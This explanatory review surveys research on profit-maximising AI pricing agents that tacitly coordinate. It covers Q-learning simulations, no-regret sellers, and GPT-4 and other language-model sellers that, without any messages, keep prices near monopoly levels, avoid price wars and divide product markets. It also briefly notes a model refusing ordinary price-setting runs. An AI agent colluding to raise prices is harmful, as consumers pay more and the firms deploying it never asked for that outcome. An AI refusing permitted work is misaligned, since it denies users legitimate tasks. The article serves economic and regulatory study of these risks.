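# How profit-seeking AI agents behave together in markets, from price coordination to regulatory arbitrage and lock-in

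## The subject and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps without anyone approving each one. Firms can use agents to set prices, buy supplies or place orders in financial markets, and when several firms do so in the same market, their agents respond to one another. For example, a handful of shops on a retail platform might sell similar desk lamps. Each shop has an agent set its prices, with the single instruction to maximise profit. No shop mentions its rivals, and the agents exchange no messages. Some time later, every lamp costs a third more, and prices stay at that level. None of the shops asked for this, and customers who compare lamps find no cheaper alternative.

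In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a report from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) describe four steps that can lead to this outcome. Firms program their software to adjust prices for profit, with rivals' prices as an input. One agent tries a slightly higher price. A rival's agent detects the change and raises its own price too, keeping its share of customers while earning a better margin. The first agent then records that the higher price increased its profit, and keeps that price or raises it further.

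Price coordination is the best-studied case, but the same instruction can lead a population of agents to share other behaviors. They may all take quick gains that cause harm later or to someone else, or all follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

### What such agents already do

Software was setting prices well before language models arrived. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, where over a third of vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. Newer agents run on large language models, which read text about their situation and can work from much looser instructions. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives the example of telling an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. It is hard to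 say how many firms let a language model set their prices, because firms rarely disclose what pricing software they use.

Buying by AI agents is easier to observe. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, describes agents that already shop, negotiate and search for products, though imperfectly. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) report that Amazon's Alexa for Shopping now fills carts and makes routine purchases, and that Google has announced a common protocol to connect AI interfaces, merchants and payment providers. On 24 November 2026, Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK. The same day, the country's Competition and Markets Authority, the CMA (2026), stated that ordinary consumer law applies to such products and that it expects similar ones within months. France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence,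 had already issued an opinion on competition among suppliers of agents, *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026).

Hammond, Chan and colleagues wrote in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (February 2025) that groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare but already traded million-dollar assets.

### A market small enough to calculate

Suppose only two shops, A and B, sell lamps. Each lamp costs either shop 10. In each round, a shop sells 30 lamps, minus 3 for every unit of its own price, plus 2 for every unit of its rival's price. A shop that raises its price therefore loses customers, some of them to the other shop. A shop's profit is its margin per lamp times the number of lamps it sells.

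| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 75 | 75 |
| 16 | 15 | 72 | 85 |
| 16 | 16 | 84 | 84 |
| 17 | 17 | 91 | 91 |
| 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 17 | 20 | 133 | 40 |
| 22 | 22 | 96 | 96 |

The competitive price here is 15. When both shops charge it, neither can earn more in that round by changing its own price alone. Game theorists call such a combination a Nash equilibrium. The competitive price is above the cost of 10 because the lamps are similar but not identical, so a shop that charges slightly more keeps some of its customers.

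The monopoly price is 20, which a single owner of both shops would choose because it gives the largest combined profit. Buyers pay 5 more per lamp than at the competitive price, and they buy 20 lamps a round instead of 30.

Researchers need a way to state where between these two points a market has ended up. They use the profit gain index:

(average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

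At a price of 15 the index is 0, and at the monopoly price of 20 it is 1. If both shops charge 17, it is (91 − 75) ÷ (100 − 75), or 0.64, even though the price has risen only 40% of the way from 15 to 20. This is because the first few price increases add most of the extra profit. In a price war the index drops below 0.

The index also doesn't show why profits are high. Calvano and colleagues discuss earlier simulations in which programs earned high profits even though they had no memory of past prices and so couldn't punish an undercutter. They suspect those programs had failed to learn their best strategy. For this reason, economists often reserve the word collusion for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment. Looser definitions are more convenient when the cause is still in dispute. Tacit coordination then means prices above the competitive level without any agreement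 or message, explicit agreement means a price floor or a division of the market that agents settle by exchanging messages, and collusion covers both. None of these terms implies that anyone broke a law.

The table also shows a gap in the four-step story. Suppose both shops charge 15 and A raises its price to 16. A's profit falls from 75 to 72, while B's rises to 85. If B also moves to 16, it earns 84, slightly less than if it stays at 15. An agent that considers only the current round therefore has no reason to match the increase, and A is left with a lower profit. The incentive to undercut is stronger at higher prices. When both charge 20, a shop that cuts its price to 17 earns 133 instead of 100 and leaves its rival with 40.

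So it matters a good deal how much an agent values later rounds, which the discount factor expresses as a number between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a profit of 100 counts as 90 today if it comes in the next round, and as 81 if it comes the round after that. An endless run of 100 per round is worth 1,000 at that discount factor, but only 200 at 0.5. The agent maximises the expected sum of δᵗπₜ, where πₜ is the profit in round t and δ is the discount factor. A patient agent, one with a high δ, may pass up the extra 33 from undercutting if its rival would respond with low prices for long enough.

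### Emergence, conventions and norms

Darius and colleagues call a behaviour emergent when it belongs to the whole system, arises from the interaction of the parts, and cannot be deduced from any single part. Taken strictly, the last condition is too strong for the lamp market, where anyone who knows the demand and both programs could work out the result. The useful condition is weaker, namely that neither reading one agent's instruction nor testing that agent by itself reveals the pattern.

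An emergent pattern may also profit no one. Hammond and colleagues describe two simple pricing bots on Amazon in 2011 that adjusted to each other's prices until both offered a biology textbook for $24 million. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a seller's agent and a buyer's agent can miss a trade that would benefit both sides. Both agents follow the same fairness rule, an equal split of the gains from trade, but they estimate the product's value to the buyer differently. Suppose the product costs 10 to supply. The seller's agent estimates its value to the buyer at 30 and asks for 20, while the buyer's agent estimates it at 16 and offers 13. They do not trade, although even on the lower estimate both sides would gain at any price between 10 and 16.

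Some patterns persist because of what each participant expects of the others. The simplest kind is a convention, which each participant follows because it expects the rest to. For example, driving on either side of the road works, but once most drivers have settled on one side, nobody gains by choosing the other. Hammond and colleagues ran a small demonstration with two copies of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. They trained one on the American practice of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian rule of pulling left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training.

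In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that a person follows a norm on condition that two expectations hold. The empirical expectation is that enough other people follow it. The normative expectation is that enough other people think one should follow it, and may punish those who don't. A convention requires only the empirical expectation, because following it already serves the person's own interest. People brush their teeth regardless of either expectation.

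Norms need the additional expectation because they govern situations in which interests conflict. In a single round between the lamp shops, knowing that B will charge 20 gives A a reason to charge 17. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive game, because both shops do better if neither undercuts the other, but each does better still if it alone undercuts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out Bicchieri's argument that a norm changes such a game. Once people expect compliance and disapproval of cheating, they come to prefer cooperating with those who cooperate. The game then becomes a coordination game, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable.

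Prices alone are not enough to tell whether a shared high price among agents is a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in repeated games of this type, the action that punishes a cheat is the same as cheating. When B drops its price after A has undercut it, B may be punishing A or just pursuing customers. The programs that Calvano and colleagues studied store a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price after each recent history of prices. Nothing in the table represents what a rival approves of. Such programs can sustain a high price through the expected consequences of undercutting, without any normative expectation. The case is less clear for language-model agents, which learn from text full of human norms and can write about fairness or retaliation. Where the evidence doesn't show what agents expect of each other, "coordinated equilibrium" is the safer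 term, because it means only a joint pattern from which no agent gains by departing alone.

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that it satisfies or escapes the wording of a rule while defeating the rule's purpose. If the law capped the price of a lamp at 18, an agent could charge 18 and add a compulsory handling fee of 2.

Lock-in is a state that persists because leaving it is costly or needs many parties to move together, even if another state would be better. Human norms are often locked in this way. Bicchieri has pointed out that corruption can bring a society close to collapse and still continue, because the damage gives no single person a reason to stop while others carry on. Each person has a threshold, which is the share of others who must change before that person will. Critical mass is the share at which enough thresholds are met for the rest to follow.

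### Two classifications of the risks between agents

Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, leave out any risk that a single AI system could pose in much the same way. They sort the rest by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as with the emergency vehicles. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for all of them. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, and markets are the standard case.

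They also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that belong only to the group) and weaknesses in security. In business, selection pressure arises because firms will keep the agents that earn the most. They expect that better communication and reasoning should reduce miscoordination but may make conflict and collusion worse, because those failures come from the agents' incentives, and more capable agents act on their incentives more effectively.

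The Fraunhofer report sorts 17 risks into seven groups, several of which correspond to stages in a system's life. Start-up risks come from early decisions that later ones repeat. Limit risks are bad patterns that a system settles into over time, such as herding, where agents copy one another. Exit risks arise when agents leave. The other groups concern communication, coalitions, shared resources, and simple risks that combine into complicated ones. Tacit collusion falls under coalitions, on the reasoning that agents can form a coalition just by observing each other.

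Darius and colleagues derived these groups from published work and from two imagined settings, an electricity grid and a welfare office, so the list shows what could happen but not how often. The report's treatment of prices is also open to question. It describes tacit collusion as an unstable process in which every increase encourages another. In the lamp market, however, the shops have a reason to stop raising prices, because both earn less at 22 than at 20. Prices also settled in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, typically somewhat below the monopoly level.

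Neither classification has an entry for regulatory arbitrage. The closest match is a passage in the Fraunhofer welfare scenario, where agents acting for citizens find procedural loopholes that spread among agents until officials close them.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most evidence on how profit-seeking agents behave together comes from simulated markets, mainly for practical reasons. A researcher who writes the demand formula knows the competitive and monopoly profits exactly and can calculate the index, whereas an outsider studying a real market usually doesn't know the firms' costs or software. In a simulation, the researcher can also cut one agent's price by hand and record how the others respond.

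That control requires assumptions about demand, patience and time. The programs in the study by Calvano and colleagues typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, far more than many real sellers could devote to experiments, although prices began to rise much earlier. Language-model agents start with knowledge from their training, so results about one kind of agent may not apply to the other. Hadfield and Koh noted in September 2025 that few tests of agents in groups existed.

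Field evidence is thinner. Hadfield and Koh, like Hammond and colleagues, cite German petrol retailing, where stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. According to Hammond and colleagues, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, which they take as a strong sign that the software learned to collude. The rise makes it hard to argue that the problem exists only in simulations, but a margin measures how much stations earned per litre, so the strategy that produced it has to be inferred.

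## How self-learning pricing programs come to hold prices up

In economists' standard account, two sellers could keep prices high without an agreement by each following a trigger strategy. Each charges the high price as long as the other does, but if either undercuts, both return to the competitive price permanently. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) traces this strategy to Friedman's work on repeated games. It works only if the sellers are patient enough, and economists can calculate the discount factor, or weight on future profits, that they need.

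### When a high price sustains itself

Suppose a seller earns C in each round while both hold the high price, D in the round in which it undercuts, and N in each round at the competitive price. With a discount factor of δ, holding the high price forever is worth C ÷ (1 − δ). Undercutting brings in D once and N from then on, which is worth D + δN ÷ (1 − δ). Holding is at least as good as undercutting when

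δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − N)

The top of the fraction is the one-round gain from undercutting. The bottom is the gap between the undercutting profit and the competitive profit.

For the two lamp shops at the monopoly price of 20, C is 100, D is 133 and N is 75. The discount factor must therefore be at least 33 ÷ 58, or 0.57. A smaller price increase requires much less patience. If both shops charge 17, each earns 91, and the best undercut (to 16) earns 96, so a discount factor of 5 ÷ 21, or 0.24, is enough.

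The formula becomes simpler when the goods are identical. Suppose n shops sell the same lamp and every buyer goes to the cheapest. Competition then drives profit to zero. If all the shops charge the monopoly price, they share the monopoly profit M and each earns M ÷ n. A shop that charges a penny less takes almost all of M. The minimum discount factor is therefore (M − M ÷ n) ÷ M, which is 1 − 1 ÷ n. Two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, and five need 0.8. The minimum rises with the number of sellers because each one's share of M is smaller, so each has more to gain by undercutting.

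A round is the time rivals take to respond. For a firm that discounts profit by 10% a year, the discount factor is about 0.99 from one month to the next and even closer to 1 from one hour to the next. Software that reacts within the hour therefore makes the condition easier to meet.

The threat also has to be credible. A threat to return to the competitive price is credible because no seller gains by being the only one to depart from that price. Abreu later worked out more flexible schemes, in which a limited punishment phase restarts if any seller fails to carry it out.

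The condition doesn't explain how sellers would reach a high price. With a discount factor of 0.6, the lamp shops could sustain a price of 17, 18, 19 or 20, but they could also stay at 15. People might agree on one of these prices by talking, but self-learning programs have only trial and error.

### Q-learning

Most of the experiments use Q-learning, a method Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price it can charge. If the program remembers only the previous round, a situation is the pair of prices the two sellers charged in that round. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and then choosing the prices with the highest estimates afterwards.

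In each round the program finds the row for the current situation and usually charges the price with the highest entry. It then observes its profit and the rival's price, which together with its own price determines the next row. Finally it corrects the one cell it has just used:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit this round + δ × highest entry in the next row)

The learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. Suppose both lamp shops charged 17 last round, and the cell in A's table for charging 17 again holds 880. A charges 17, B charges 18, and A earns 105. The highest entry in the next row is 900. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.9, the cell rises to 0.85 × 880 + 0.15 × (105 + 0.9 × 900), or about 885.

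A program that always chose the highest entry would never learn about the other prices, so these programs make some choices at random. In the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, the probability of a random choice in round t is e^(−βt), which falls from 1 toward zero. In the version they examined most closely, about two choices in three are still random after 100,000 rounds, and about one in fifty after a million.

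The program uses its rival's last price only as part of a row label, so the procedure doesn't involve the rival's consent. Still, the table can come to contain something that works like a threat. Suppose B's program tends to charge a low price after A undercuts it. Each time A's program undercuts, it earns a high profit and then moves to a row with low entries. This lowers its estimate for undercutting, and it eventually stops.

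Two programs are not guaranteed to get this far. A single Q-learning program in a stable environment eventually finds the best policy if it experiments enough, but when two learn at once, each keeps changing the environment the other is learning about.

### What the programs did in the 2020 experiment

Calvano and colleagues gave two Q-learning programs similar but not identical products, each costing 1 to make. Buyers could also buy nothing. Seller 1's sales at prices p₁ and p₂ were

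e^(4(2 − p₁)) ÷ (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

and seller 2's followed the same pattern. In a long critique of the experiment, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, put the competitive price at 1.47 and the monopoly price at 1.93. Moving from one to the other raises each seller's profit by 51%. The programs chose among 15 prices spanning that range and a little beyond it. They remembered one round, and their discount factor was 0.95.

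Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for every combination of 100 learning rates and 100 experimentation rates. They counted a session as settled once neither program's preferred price had changed in any row for 100,000 rounds. With both rates at the middle of their ranges, sessions took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle.

The profit gain index ended between 0.70 and 0.90 across the settings, and at 0.85 in the most closely studied version. In 28% of sessions both programs charged the same constant price, and in 37% they charged constant but different prices. In the rest, prices moved in a repeating cycle, usually two rounds long.

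Two variations suggest that the prospect of later rounds matters. Programs without memory, which cannot respond to an undercut, earned little more than competitive profits. With memory but a discount factor of 0.35, the index was only 0.16, of which the coarse list of prices alone could account for about 0.12. In theory, a trigger strategy needs a discount factor of about 0.40 to sustain the monopoly price in this market. The results don't match the theory perfectly, since profits began to fall while the discount factor was still well above 0.40 and rose slightly again when it was below 0.35.

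In the best-known part of the experiment, the researchers waited until the programs had settled, forced one of them to cut its price for a single round, and then let both carry on as before. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next round, however large the forced cut was. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The cut reduced the undercutter's discounted profit by 3 to 4%, and across all starting prices it failed to raise that profit in more than 95% of cases.

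Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned a scheme of reward and punishment. It was milder than a trigger strategy, which they suggest is because one program will soon undercut by chance while both are still experimenting, and a permanent price war would then trap them. As evidence of punishment, they note that after small forced price cuts, both programs went on to charge even less than the forced price. There would be no obvious reason for prices to fall further if the system were simply drifting back to its resting point.

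### Whether the price drop is a punishment

Some critics argue that such programs keep prices high because they have failed to learn that undercutting pays. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found high prices among Q-learning programs that had no memory or gave later rounds no weight, so the threat of retaliation could not have kept prices up. Hansen, Misra and Pai found that two identical programs can also keep prices high if they experiment in step with each other, because they never observe what happens when only one of them cuts its price.

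Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, responded to the first of these findings by comparing two ways of experimenting. They used a market for identical goods that cost 1 and that buyers would purchase for up to 2. In one version, every cell started with an unrealistically high value and the program made no random choices. It tried a price, got a worse result than the cell's value implied, lowered that value and moved on to the next price. These programs settled well above cost even without memory. When the cells started at neutral values and the program experimented at random, memoryless programs almost always ended at 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Patient programs with memory still reached more than 80% of the monopoly profit.

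This is a good answer to the claim that Q-learning sellers overcharge under any conditions. It doesn't establish what the patient programs have learned, because the evidence for that comes from the forced price cut. Den Boer and colleagues showed, in a simplified market with two possible prices, that strategies without reward and punishment can produce the same drop and recovery. Epivent and Lambin forced a program to raise its price instead and saw the same price war. In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues replied that trigger strategies also respond to price increases, so the coordination could still be genuine, though they called the behaviour puzzling.

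Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs, froze the tables and repeated the forced cut. The published pattern appeared again, with prices returning in 98% of pairs. A forced increase to the monopoly price had a similar effect. The rival's price fell from 1.78 to about 1.51, and then both prices recovered. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible combinations of prices led back to the same resting point, so prices in those pairs would have recovered after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had seen this too, in 92% of their sessions, and had taken it as evidence that the programs restart cooperation.

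A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of the new pairs, much as before. The more damaging result is that sellers could gain by exploiting their rivals over more rounds. For each program, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against its frozen partner, however many rounds it took. That plan raised profit by 17.5% on average, and in every pair but one, at least one program could have gained. When matched with an opponent that actually used a trigger strategy, the programs undercut it and then accepted permanently low prices. The size of the table didn't prevent them from learning to punish, since a punishment rule written by hand fitted into it.

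These results are hard to reconcile with those of Calvano and colleagues in 2020, who found that in about half of their sessions each program was playing a best response at the prices it actually reached, and that the average loss from not doing so was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe those losses as covering one step at a time, which may explain part of the difference. They also trained their programs differently, for a fixed two million rounds, restarting from random prices every 10,000 rounds.

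*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) found some evidence for deterrence in a different setting, where demand varied and Q-learning programs could see its current level. At every level of demand, the expected loss from any undercut was larger than the expected gain. If the tests covered only one undercut at a time, they could have missed the longer plans that were profitable in the 2026 audit. The finding that these programs reach high prices looks reliable, since even critics reproduce it. But the claim that high prices last because undercutting would be unprofitable is now doubtful, at least for the standard Q-learning experiment.

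### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can be high without retaliation or error, the only explanations considered possible in the argument over Q-learning. In their main model, two sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to produce. Prices range from just above 0 to 1, and buyers take one unit in total whatever the price. The monopoly price is therefore 1, and the competitive price is close to 0.

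The first seller uses a no-regret program. Regret is how much more the best single fixed price would have earned than the program did over the same rounds. With a no-regret program, average regret per round is guaranteed to shrink towards zero whatever the rival does. Many standard learning methods have this property.

The second seller sets its price at random each round, with fixed odds. It does not respond to the first seller's prices, so it cannot punish that seller.

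Suppose the second seller picks its price at random between 0 and 1, with every price equally likely. If the first seller, the no-regret program, charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. That is highest at p = 0.5, so the program ends up charging about 0.5 and earning about 0.25 per round. The second seller makes the sale when its price is below 0.5, which happens in half of the rounds. Its average price in those rounds is 0.25, so it earns 0.125 per round on average. Buyers therefore pay 0.375 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price near zero.

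The second seller can earn more with other odds. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (October 2025) described the best ones, which put a high probability on very high prices and lower probabilities on a wide range of prices below them. The no-regret program then earns the most by pricing near the top of the range. It makes a sale a little over a third of the time, when the second seller draws an even higher price, and loses the other rounds to a lower price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the outcome for markets with up to 200 possible prices. Each seller earns about 0.37 per round, and buyers pay about 0.74 of the monopoly price. High profits don't depend on these exact odds, because any strategy that earns the second seller at least as much as uniformly random pricing leaves both sellers with a substantial share of the monopoly profit.

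Prices can stay high even when neither seller is making a mistake. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed this by giving the first seller a stronger kind of program, one with no swap regret. In hindsight, such a program could not have done noticeably better by replacing one of its prices with another wherever it had used it, for example by charging 0.6 every time it had charged 0.8. Against this program, no strategy beats the best fixed odds by more than a vanishing amount per round. Nothing beats the best fixed price against fixed odds, and the program has found that price. Neither seller can gain by switching to a different program, so the high prices are an equilibrium. If both sellers use no-swap-regret programs, however, prices fall to the competitive level.

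This shows that competent sellers can keep prices high without threats. Jason Hartline, a computer scientist whose own work covers the case where both programs have no swap regret, told Quanta Magazine that he does not consider the outcome collusion. In his view, collusion takes two parties, so each must be able to decline to take part. The outcome still counts as tacit coordination, which does not require a threat.

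Some threat remains even though neither program contains a rule for punishing undercutting. If the second seller charged low prices all the time, low prices would begin to look best in hindsight, and the no-regret program would lower its prices too. The second seller therefore loses something by undercutting too often. Anyone drafting a ban on programs that retaliate would have to decide whether this ordinary adjustment counts as retaliation. If it does, the ban would cover most learning software.

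### Training time

At one price change an hour, 850,000 rounds take 97 years. Den Boer and colleagues have raised this objection since 2022, and the final version of *Artificial Collusion*, published in *Management Science* in June 2026, adds that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's own objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first 100 rounds account for more than 99% of the total value of a steady stream of profit. Profit earned after several hundred thousand rounds therefore adds almost nothing to the total the program is designed to maximize.

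Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They noted that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. They also expected more advanced methods to learn faster, because Q-learning corrects only one cell at a time and treats neighbouring prices such as 1.78 and 1.82 as unrelated.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested that last conjecture in the same kind of market. Its programs use neural networks, so one observation also changes the estimates for nearby prices, and they experiment most where their estimates are least certain. They maximise average profit per round, so they need no discount factor. High prices could emerge within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of the tests, the response to a one-round deviation made the deviation unprofitable. In the others, the gain available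 from deviating was typically a few hundredths of a percent, so there was little pressure to lower prices.

At one round an hour, 50,000 rounds still take about six years, longer than the couple of years over which margins rose at German petrol stations. Frick has greatly weakened the objection that learning takes too long, but has not fully answered it. The objection may not apply to language-model sellers at all, because firms can use them without training them for a particular market, as Garra (2026) points out in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*.

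### Exploitable programs and matching settings

A firm would also have to want such a program. In the 2026 version of their critique, den Boer and colleagues report that the first alternative pricing rule they tried outperformed Q-learning. They also note that in the experiments, both competitors are committed to the same program, started at the same time with the same settings and list of prices. They argue that this much matching suggests the firms would need an explicit agreement first. They advise competition authorities to concentrate on software that firms use to carry out a cartel or design with collusion in mind.

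In response to the first point, Calvano and colleagues argued from the small losses they measured that even a very clever opponent could gain little once the programs had finished learning. They left open whether a rival could exploit the programs during learning. The 17.5% gain in the 2026 audit undercuts their argument. It also suggests how the high prices could end, since a rival with better software could find and use the profitable plan.

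Their reply about the settings is stronger, because they varied many of them. The index was 0.70 with 100 possible prices instead of 15, and 0.71 when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's. It was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, in line with the theory that collusion gets harder as sellers are added. These checks are useful because, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) observes, the literature has with few exceptions studied only two sellers. The least favourable case was a market that another seller entered and left at random, where the index fell below 0.60 and undercutting was often profitable.

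All of these variations used Q-learning on both sides, and Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested different kinds of program against each other. The result on no-regret programs partly fills that gap, because its two sellers use quite different software and still arrive at high prices. Coordination also depends on timing. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) found that sellers coordinated more when a program could detect and react to its competitor's current price change, and that random noise in the timing of updates could reduce coordination.

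A shared design also doesn't guarantee coordination. When Calvano and colleagues gave programs that had already settled new partners, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did the same with frozen tables, and their index, which was based on prices, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Each pair of programs had learned a convention that was of little use with other partners, so installing a program trained elsewhere would not by itself bring high prices. If the program kept learning, however, it could rebuild much of the coordination with its new rival, which in the 2020 experiment took less than a tenth of the original time.

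## Language-model sellers, when they coordinate and when they do not

Language-model sellers don't need the long training that Q-learning requires, because they follow written instructions and have already learned from a large body of text, including textbook accounts of competition. Experiments with them typically last a few hundred rounds, and in some, prices settle within the first 30.

### What a seller reads and writes

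In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024; latest version August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer introduced the design that most later studies follow. They took the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, with a cost of 1, a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92, and replaced the Q-learning programs with language models.

In each round, the model receives a prompt that opens with an instruction to maximise long-run profit. The prompt then gives the cost per unit, a price above which nobody will buy, and two short files, one of plans and one of insights, that the model wrote in the previous round. After these comes a table of the model's own prices, sales and profits, and its rival's prices, for the last 100 rounds. The model replies with its observations, new versions of both files and a price. The prompt does not include the demand formula or mention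 that the rival is also a machine.

The files matter because the model otherwise has no record of earlier rounds. Fish and colleagues tested this by making GPT-4 the only seller in a market. It found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its files, but in only 6 of 12 when the software erased them after every round. The other four models they tried at the time never found that price, and one of them, Claude 2.1, refused to set prices in two of its three runs.

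### Prices under two instructions

The main experiment ran in December 2023 and January 2024 with a 2023 version of GPT-4. It consisted of 42 runs of 300 rounds each, with 21 runs for each of two instructions. Both instructions made long-run profit the top priority and included exploring different strategies. The first added that the model should avoid actions that "undermine profitability", while the second added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

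Prices ended above the competitive level under both instructions. Under the second, they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, and the profit gain index was 0.55. Under the first, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

The sentence about selling more at a lower price gave the model no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked models with either instruction whether a lower price would typically sell more, the answer was yes 20 times out of 20. A shop owner choosing between these two wordings would have little reason to expect such different prices. Asking the model wouldn't help much either, since ChatGPT answered in October 2024 that it would not help a user collude.

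The wording of instructions also affected profits in auctions. Bidders told that lower bids mean lower payments made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for bidders told that higher bids win more often.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first instruction, using GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, at a high reasoning setting. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. The profit gain index was 0.43 for average profits and 0.60 for the median, so the newer model still kept prices well above the competitive level but gained less profit by doing so than GPT-4 had. In follow-up work they found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models.

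### Plans that warn of price wars

The models' written plans suggest that prices stayed high partly because the sellers were avoiding price wars. Fish and colleagues split the plans from all 42 runs into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mention a price war, but 221 of those are closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 come from sellers given the first instruction, which produced the higher prices.

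To test whether the model's plans cause high prices or only accompany them, Fish and colleagues returned each run to an early round, replaced the plan with a sentence warning against price wars, and let the model choose a price again. The new prices were 0.039 higher on average. The procedure also deleted the model's insights, which could have changed prices by itself. But prices fell by 0.038 when the inserted sentences recommended undercutting, so the deletion cannot explain both results. The plans affect prices, but the effect is small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices.

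It is less clear that undercutting would start a price war. Fish and colleagues measured how each seller's price followed its rival's previous price. Under the first instruction, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower, the seller's price in the next round was predicted to be only about 0.01 lower. Under the second, the predicted difference was 0.002. They read this as consistent with reward and punishment, with stronger responses under the instruction that led to higher prices.

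If so, the punishment is mild. If both sellers charge 1.80 and one permanently cuts to 1.70, the response measured under the first instruction implies that the rival would lower its price by only about 0.02 in the end, and the undercutter would earn roughly 6% more than before. The measurement covers ordinary play, so it could miss a stronger reaction to a large, deliberate cut. Still, the models may be avoiding price wars that their rivals would not have fought.

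### Divided products and optimised instructions

Firms can also coordinate by staying out of each other's markets. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, simulated a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to sell and the total amount determines the price. Two firms, run by GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, could each sell two products, and each had lower costs for a different one. Without exchanging messages, each firm withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply.

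This could look like ordinary specialisation, but an example shows the difference. Suppose two firms can both sell lamps and rugs, and the price of each product is 100 minus the total quantity sold. One firm makes lamps for 40 and rugs for 50, and the other has the reverse costs. If they compete, both sell both products at a price of about 63, and each firm earns 722. If each sells only the product it makes more cheaply, the price rises to 70 and each earns 900. In every round, a firm that stays out of its rival's product forgoes the extra 100 it could make by returning before the rival responded. With costs this close, cost differences alone would not keep the firms apart. If the higher cost were above 70, however, each firm would stay out of the other's product without coordination.

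Fish and colleagues wrote their instructions by hand, while Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, had a language model improve the sellers' instructions. Two sellers started with no strategic guidance and played several simulated markets. Another model then read the full records and wrote general advice for the sellers to use in the next round of simulations. Tian barred this model from giving market-specific numbers or using the advice as a secret communication channel.

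After three rounds of revision, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly level. The advice included keeping a stable discount relative to the rival and avoiding ties. It also worked in markets with different demand that the optimising model had not seen. Total profit was split more evenly but did not change significantly, because the sellers were already charging high prices.

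The setup also made coordination easier, because both sellers received the same advice from a model that had read both their records. This is closer to two shops buying software from one supplier than to two shops each tuning their own. Tian's result doesn't show that sellers optimised separately would reach the same outcome.

### Unequal patience and unequal data

All of these experiments could be misleading if real sellers differ from one another more than the simulated ones did. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested several such differences, one at a time. They used the same demand formula and an open 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each condition had 10 runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. Sellers could meet this rule at high or low prices, so coordination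 has to be judged from the price level.

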